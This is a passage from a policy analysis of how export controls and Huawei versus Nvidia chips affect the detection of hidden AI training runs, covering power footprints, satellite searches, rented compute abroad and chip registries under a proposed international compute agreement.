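How well this works depends on the links between the sites. Large companies have already trained models across separate buildings over their own fast networks. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre. Training over the ordinary internet is also possible, but on a far smaller scale. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. By the six-operations rule, training it on one trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/200 of the smallest run that using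 910Cs would push over the 10 MW line. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless count training methods that need less communication among the trends that will make any limit on compute harder to enforce.

A state with good private links between its sites could probably train a large model across them, but the public evidence for training over slow connections covers only small models. Slow links would also lower utilisation, which would raise the total power the run needs.

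Worse chips make this approach harder. In the twenty-site example, replacing the H100s with enough 910Cs for the same run would raise each site's power draw from 6 MW to about 8 MW at the low power ratio of 1.3, and to about 13 MW at the central ratio of 2.2. At the central ratio, every site would be above the line.

The evader could use more sites instead, but each one adds a chance of discovery. A run the size of Grok 4's needs at least 14 sites of under 10 MW with GB200s and 31 with 910Cs, at equal utilisation in FP16. If inspectors had a 5% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they would have a 51% chance of finding at least one of the 14 and an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 31. The 5% is again only illustrative. Finding one site wouldn't necessarily reveal the others, but it would give investigators a reason to look for them.

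This is the strongest case that worse chips make detection easier, because it doesn't depend on any one site exceeding a threshold. It does depend on inspectors having some chance of finding small sites. Below 10 MW, they would have to rely mainly on people and records, since satellite images rarely help at that size. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for buildings, partly because many sites can operate as one cluster.

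### Better training methods

If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, the time it takes for better methods to cancel a given power ratio is

> Months = 12 × ln(power ratio) ÷ ln(3)

On this basis, the rated ratio of 2.3 between the 910C and the GB200 would take about 9 months to cancel, and the central ratio of 4.0 would take 15 months. The 2.3 ratio would take 14 months if the required computation only halved each year, and 6 months if it fell fivefold each year.

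Better methods help a developer with GB200s just as much, so at any given time the evader with 910Cs still needs 2.3 times as much power for the same capability. But the power threshold stays fixed, so a site below it can train increasingly capable models. An agreement could lower its limit on training compute to keep up, as Koopmanschap and Barten say it would have to, but a violator could then exceed the limit with a smaller site. The 10²⁴ ceiling is already low enough that a violator could exceed it while staying under 10 MW, even with H20s.

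An evader also needs access to the improvements. Much of the progress so far has come from published research and openly released models, including DeepSeek's. If companies publish less, or if an agreement restricts research as well as training, an isolated project would have to make more of the advances itself and would progress more slowly.

Grok 4 gives a rough idea of how much more time worse chips allow for detection. Its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 13 times what a 10 MW site of GB200s can do in 100 days, and 31 times what a 10 MW site of 910Cs can do. If the required computation keeps falling threefold a year, the GB200 site could train a model with Grok 4's capabilities in 100 days by late 2027, about 28 months after Grok 4's release in July 2025. The 910C site could do so by the summer of 2028, about 37 months after the release. In the central case, the dates are early 2028 and the spring of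 2029.

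## How chip controls and detection affect each other

An evader that waits for better training methods still has to obtain chips, and export controls limit both their number and their quality. The argument that worse chips are easier to detect depends on the training run staying the same size and the cluster growing to fit it. A developer that can't get enough chips may have to shrink the run or spread it over more time, and its cluster then draws less power than an unrestricted rival's. Controls also affect which country a cluster is in, who owns the building, and whether anyone outside keeps a record of the chips.

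### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million accelerators. Its median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much wider because Nvidia's chips are more powerful. Huawei's 2026 chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6%.

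The main limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's stockpile of foreign-made HBM is running out, and CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, are only beginning to make it in volume. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, only a fifth of CXMT's output of HBM3 is usable, and South Korean companies began shipping that generation in 2022. Huawei has responded by putting slower memory into half of its chips.

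| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's 950PR is a poor chip for training. Without it, Huawei can supply about 500,000 H100-equivalents for training in a year. A run the size of Grok 4's, in FP16 over 100 days at 35% utilisation, needs about 167,000 H100-equivalents, which is a third of that supply and less than 1% of Nvidia's output. If all the chips were 910Cs, the run would need 212,000, or half of the year's 910C production. At the 16% utilisation that Huawei reached on its large MoE model, it would need about 460,000 910Cs, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make.

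Huawei says it has put more than 1,000 of its 384-chip Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs into service, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. A Grok-sized cluster would take about 550 of them. ChinaTalk, working from demand instead of chip shipments, estimates that all model training in China uses roughly 298 million H100-hours a year. The Grok-sized run alone would take about 400 million. ChinaTalk's estimate relies on one disclosed DeepSeek run and a good deal of guesswork, so the comparison shows only the order of magnitude.

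Without foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the shortage would be much worse. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible and estimates that it would cost over $40 billion.

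These figures suggest that controls make a hidden frontier-scale run easier to catch, mainly because chips are scarce rather than because of power use. An evader that took half of a year's 910Cs would leave other Chinese customers short, and analysts who compare Huawei's sales with known sites might notice the missing chips. This is an inference from the production estimates, and it applies only to very large runs. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 4,200 910C chips at 35% utilisation, or 1% of the year's output, which is too few for anyone to notice.

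Chip scarcity can also make a cluster smaller and harder to find. Huawei's Horinger campus has less than a fifth of the power of Colossus 2, even though its chips are far less efficient. A company able to buy unlimited Nvidia chips would probably have built a larger campus that was easier to see.

### Whether cheap electricity makes up for weak chips

SemiAnalysis argued in its study of the CloudMatrix that China can use inefficient chips because it has electricity to spare. Some supporters of strict controls agree that China has the electricity. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, McGuire grants that China matches or beats the United States in electricity generation and everything else AI needs except computing hardware.

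The prices support this. In Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, power costs about 0.36 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and outside air is cool enough to cool data centres directly on more than 200 days a year, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Both figures come from a promotional release by the city. China's wind and solar farms also sometimes produce more power than the grid can use, and an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy says data centres can absorb some of the surplus.

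The same release contains the best evidence against the argument. China Mobile's computing centre in Hohhot paid about 290 million yuan for electricity in 2025, more than 70% of its operating expenses. At 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that is an average load of about 92 MW. If its chips had needed twice as much power for the same work, it would have paid twice as much for electricity. But operating expenses normally exclude the cost of buying the chips. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, enough chips to draw 92 MW would cost around $1 billion, while the electricity costs about $43 million a year.

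China could also power all the AI chips Huawei makes. If a 950PR needs as much power as a 950DT, all 1.5 million chips from 2026 would draw about 2.5 gigawatts, not counting cooling. Envision plans more than 2 gigawatts for one campus in Ulanqab. Cheap electricity lets Chinese companies run weak chips at little extra cost, but it doesn't help Huawei make more of them, and for now the supply of chips is a tighter limit than power.

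That could change towards the end of the decade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory, counting only Chinese supply for Huawei, to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from about threefold to ninefold, so Huawei would have more chips but each would be further behind Nvidia's. On an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would draw 22 to 33 gigawatts at the 910C's efficiency. Later Ascend chips should be more efficient, but electricity would still become a significant consideration.

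Building where power is abundant also helps an evader hide among other computing centres. The Next Web reports that Horinger New Area, the district around Huawei's campus, holds 62 of them. A new 20 MW building would not stand out there, and its builders could say it was another commercial site, but analysts already watch the district closely.

### What licensed H200s would change

Loosening the controls makes clusters harder to detect by their footprint, because better chips need less power for the same computation. The table compares clusters that match 100,000 H200s, assuming that an H200 draws as much power as an H100.

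| Basis of comparison | H200 (MW) | Ascend 910C (MW) | Power ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated compute, both in FP16 | 145 | 184 | 1.3 |
| 910C at 60% of an H100 in practice | 145 | 243 | 1.7 |
| Measured training of MoE models (central case) | 145 | about 320 | 2.2 |
| Rated compute, H200 in FP8 | 145 | about 370 | 2.5 |

McGuire cites DeepSeek's researchers for the 60% figure, which gives a ratio that falls between the ratios based on specifications and on published training results. Replacing 910Cs with licensed H200s would therefore cut a cluster's power by between a fifth and three-fifths.

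A hidden run just over a 10²⁵ FLOP ceiling could escape satellite detection if it used H200s instead of 910Cs. In the central case, the run needs about 13.5 MW with 910Cs but only 6 MW with H200s, below the 10 MW that satellite searches can reliably find. It would take about 4,200 H200s, and several Chinese companies already have around 10,000 each.

In December 2025, after the Trump administration said it would allow H200 sales, McGuire described a large-scale loosening of controls in which Nvidia would export three million of the chips to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The first three million would have been more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. McGuire estimated that they would have given China more computing power than it could otherwise make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split them equally and each put its 750,000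 chips in one place, each site would be three times as powerful as the largest data centre then operating, xAI's original Colossus.

Sites have grown since then, and one with 750,000 H100-equivalents would now have about as much computing power as Meta's Prometheus and much less than Colossus 2. It would still draw about 1.1 gigawatts before cooling, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, which would make it very easy to find. Matching its computing power with 910Cs would take around 950,000 chips, over twice what Huawei can make in 2026, so the site could not be built without the H200s. Loosening chip controls therefore makes a given training run harder to detect but allows companies to build much larger sites, which are easier to detect. This might help an observer tracking China's biggest clusters, but it would make a small hidden cluster harder to find.

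The cost of using H200s would not have deterred Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress estimated that these companies could use the chips to build supercomputers about as good as the best American ones for roughly 50% more money. But Beijing has held up most of the imports, and this has not happened.

A licensed chip also leaves records that a domestic one does not. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the buyer to screen its customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, according to the Hindustan Times. If these measures work, an inspector could find out where a particular H200 is. The front company that reporters found in an empty building near Beijing suggests that the records may be unreliable, but they give the US government at least a name and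 an address to check.

### Renting compute in another country

Nvidia chips that a Chinese developer rents abroad leave no footprint in China. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the Institute for Progress estimates this rented capacity at one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Over the same period, China's total would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, and the rented share would rise from 22% to 32%. American-designed chips would supply about 65% of the total. The institute published these forecasts before the US rule of November 2026 and used them to argue for tighter limits.

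ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives a figure close to the estimate for 2026. In its model, rented compute is about a fifth of China's supply, or a third (roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents) counting only clusters large enough for frontier training. In April, before it built a new model, ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of all compute was rented, so the rented share depends heavily on the method.

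Renting chips abroad moves a large amount of power demand out of China. At the ratio of power to compute that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, a million H100-equivalents of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need about 850 MW. The same compute from 910Cs would need over 1,800 MW. ChinaTalk finds that 94% of the overseas compute Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Two belong to the operator DayOne and one to Bridge Data Centres. Most of the remaining compute is at a site of the American company Oracle on Batam, a nearby Indonesian island.

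So the buildings are known, but satellite images can't show what their tenants do. The operator has contracts, customer names and electricity bills, which the host government can demand. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A training run on a rented cluster is easier to detect than one in China if the operator cooperates, but harder if it doesn't, because the cluster doesn't stand out at a site full of others.

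Even the operator knows less when intermediaries are involved. ChinaTalk describes Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and was at one point due to rent 68.4 MW in Malaysia from Bridge. US officials have confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. 68 MW could power Blackwell chips equivalent to about 80,000 H100s.

The November rule tries to make operators find out who their customers are. Besides its limit of about 750 H100s' worth of computing for Chinese-owned customers at each data centre, several details matter for detection:

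- Data centres that share computing resources or workloads count as one, according to the National Law Review, so a tenant can't avoid the limit by splitting a run among linked sites.
- Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If an operator can't or won't answer, they have to resolve the matter before they ship.
- Chips that are already installed can need authorisation if their use changes.
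- Existing providers have to get permission by 17 February 2027, under guidance reported by VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The limit is low enough to help enforce an international agreement, although the bureau didn't design it for that. At 35% utilisation in FP16, 750 H100s could complete about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. An evader staying under the limit could break a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP at one data centre but would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵.

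The rule also has gaps, including an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks videos or products for users. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from a single company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, so a broad reading of the exemption could let much of the Johor compute through. ChinaTalk also says the rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. Before the rule appeared, the Carnegie Endowment warned that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American data centres instead. If they did, the US government would have better access to the records than it has now.

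Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine "exports" to include remote access and require cloud companies, inside and outside the United States, to verify that their customers are unrestricted or licensed. The bill was still only a proposal in mid-November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. Companies may therefore have grounds to challenge the rule in court.

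Enforcement is also uncertain for political reasons. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it strictly. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule blocks would delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028.

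Chinese companies that lose rented chips overseas will have to train at home, if they can. Sources told Reuters that the time between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to the Hindustan Times. Huawei could not fill the gap quickly, because the one million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress counts as rented exceed Huawei's entire output for 2026. Training that moves home will use less efficient chips and more power, which makes the clusters easier to find by satellite, but it will no longer appear in the records of the companies that rent out chips.

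### Counting chips made in China

Most people who design international agreements on AI would rather keep a registry of every chip and its location, and search for buildings only as a fallback. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found a registry of chip locations in seven of them, production tracking in six, and inspections of chip factories in three.

A registry is practical because few companies make the parts. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins logic and memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's HBM. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could record each chip as it leaves the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it reaches a monitored data centre. If tracking failed,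 governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

An Ascend with dies from SMIC and memory from CXMT bypasses all of this, because SMIC makes the dies without EUV machines and Chinese companies can do the packaging. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines limits how good the chip is but doesn't help anyone count the chips. In an Ascend with SMIC dies, a registry based on TSMC and the three memory makers would cover only any foreign memory that Huawei had smuggled.

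The share of chips that a registry could not cover is growing. The Swiss bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. Controls are a large part of the reason. The November rule also removed a route that let factories certify for themselves that advanced chips for Chinese designers needed no licence. The rule narrows the options for factories and packaging companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and ChinaTalk cites a *Financial Times* report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and others. Designers who lose access to TSMC will take their orders to SMIC if it has room, which moves production from a factory that a registry could cover to one that it could not.

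China's own supply chain is even more concentrated in 2026. One foundry makes nearly all the advanced logic and two companies make the HBM, though Epoch AI expects others, such as JHICC and Swaysure, to have meaningful capacity by 2030. If China joined an agreement and admitted inspectors to those factories, they could count Ascends as easily as inspectors at TSMC could count Nvidia's chips. The method fails without China's consent, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

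Outsiders can still partly monitor chip factories, which are much larger than hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten think that no one could build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today, and that even when such factories can be smaller, they will remain easier to detect than the data centres they supply. But outsiders can't tell a factory's output just from knowing that it exists. SMIC's advanced lines also make chips for Huawei's phones, and a factory looks the same from outside when it wastes fewer chips. If CXMT raised the usable share of its HBM from a fifth to two-fifths, it would double its supply to Huawei without adding a building.

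Analysts therefore estimate output from what goes into a chip, as Epoch AI did with China's stockpile of foreign memory stacks. Chinese companies bought about 13 million of these stacks, at 16 GB each, before the US controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80% of them, or about 166 million GB. Huawei's late-2024 and 2025 production, roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, used about 122 million GB, allowing for a fifth of the packages failing. The remaining 45 million GB is enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs at 128 GB each, assuming the same failure rate. If Huawei got 90% of the stockpile, it could make about 410,000 more. The extra 130,000 chips would fill 19 hidden sites of 10 MW.

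The other inputs are no more certain. Epoch AI estimates the volume of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors and calls the result highly speculative. Memory supply also can't be used to reliably count 950PR chips, which make up half of this year's production, because they probably don't use HBM. As a result, estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ. McGuire cites the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 AI chips for the whole of China, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for Huawei alone.

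Sales of factory equipment are another clue. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic in its later Ascend chips. The Dutch company Besi makes machines that bond such layers, and it reports its revenue from China every quarter. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, compared with roughly 27% in the first six months of that year, which Epoch AI treats as a noisy signal. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking such equipment alongside chips. This would give early warning of new capacity but would not show how much it produces.

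On balance, chip controls make Chinese chips harder to count. A cluster of Ascends needs more space and power than an Nvidia cluster with the same computing capacity, which makes it easier to see, but only if it is large enough for satellites to be useful. For smaller clusters, an inspector would depend on counting chips.

### Chips that nobody can account for

Even an imperfect count of chips gives an upper limit on hidden compute. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the 4.5 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI has not traced to a particular company. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They take that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

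A limit of a million H100s is far too loose to constrain a single cluster. A cluster that size would draw about 1.45 gigawatts, and in 100 days at 35% utilisation it could complete 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the highest ceiling in the proposed agreements. Satellite searches set a much tighter limit, since Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal in one place. The million-chip limit is more useful for the total across all sites. A million H100s would fill about 145 sites of 10 MW, and satellite images give little information about how many such sites exist.

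The limit also applies only if the hidden cluster uses chips without a known owner. A state could instead take over chips that belong to one of its large companies, in a data centre that is already catalogued. Tracing a chip to Alibaba doesn't show which building it is in or what it is computing.

Controls probably increase the number of unaccounted chips. The Hindustan Times reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that smuggled chips make up about a fifth of China's supply. If that share applies to the institute's total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 900,000 were smuggled, close to Koopmanschap and Barten's million. If the sales had been legal, Nvidia would have recorded the buyers. Chinese production and the difficulty of estimating the total add to the uncertainty. ChinaTalk's two tallies earlier in 2026 came to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents from supply and 2.8 million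 from demand. But its demand-side author warned that changing the assumed use of the country's chips by one percentage point would move the result by roughly 186,000, more than a Grok-sized run needs.

A hidden 10 MW site of 910Cs holds about 6,900 chips, less than half a percent of Huawei's 2026 output. To notice that they were missing, an outsider would have to know that output far more precisely than anyone now does. Even an estimate accurate to within 10% could be off by 150,000 chips, enough for about 22 such sites.

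Koopmanschap and Barten expect the problem to shrink once an agreement starts, because a working registry would cover every new chip and inspectors would only have to search for older ones. In China, the older chips would include nearly all the Ascends made before the agreement, about 2.3 million from 2025 and 2026 alone. The registry would have to start from Huawei's own sales records.
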